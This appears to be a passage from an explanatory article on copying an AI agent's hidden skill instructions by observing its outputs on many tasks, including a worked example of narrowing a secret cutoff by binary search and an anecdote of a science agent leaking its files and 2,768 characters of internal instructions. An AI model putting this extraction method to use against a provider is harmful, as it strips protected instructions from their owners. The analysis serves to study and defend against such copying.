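In outline, the copier gives the agent a series of tasks *q₁* to *qₙ*, records the results, and looks for new instructions *s′* that make another model behave the same way:

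f(s′ + qᵢ) ≈ f(s + qᵢ)

for each task *i*, where *s* is the hidden skill. The copier then checks *s′* on tasks that were not in the original series. If it does as well there, the copier has a working substitute, whatever the wording of *s*.

Blocking disclosure does not stop this because the user asks only for ordinary work and the agent does it. The agent gets no request that a defensive statement would make it refuse, and the replies contain only results, so a filter finds no disclosure to block.

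Suppose a skill tells an agent to reject any sample whose quality score is below a secret cutoff, somewhere between 0 and 1,000. Each accepted or rejected sample can rule out half of the remaining range, so after ten samples the copier has narrowed the cutoff to a range of about

1,000 / 2¹⁰ ≈ 1

The provider could refuse ever to mention the cutoff and would still give it away by applying it.

Rules that rarely apply are harder to copy. If a rule affects one task in a hundred, there is a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance that 50 randomly chosen tasks never trigger it. The copy would then look accurate in most tests but fail on the unusual cases, where an expert's knowledge may be worth the most. Rules that leave no trace in the results can't be recovered this way, although a copier would seldom need them.

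A provider can slow copying by limiting the number of tasks or hiding the intermediate steps, since researchers learn more from a visible sequence of tool calls than from a final answer. But hiding the steps also hurts honest customers. A scientist who uses an agent to analyze data needs to know how it reached the result to check the work and describe the method to others. Gui and colleagues first noticed the problem during routine use of a science agent, when they asked it to reproduce its results and it disclosed three executable files and 2,768 characters of its internal instructions.
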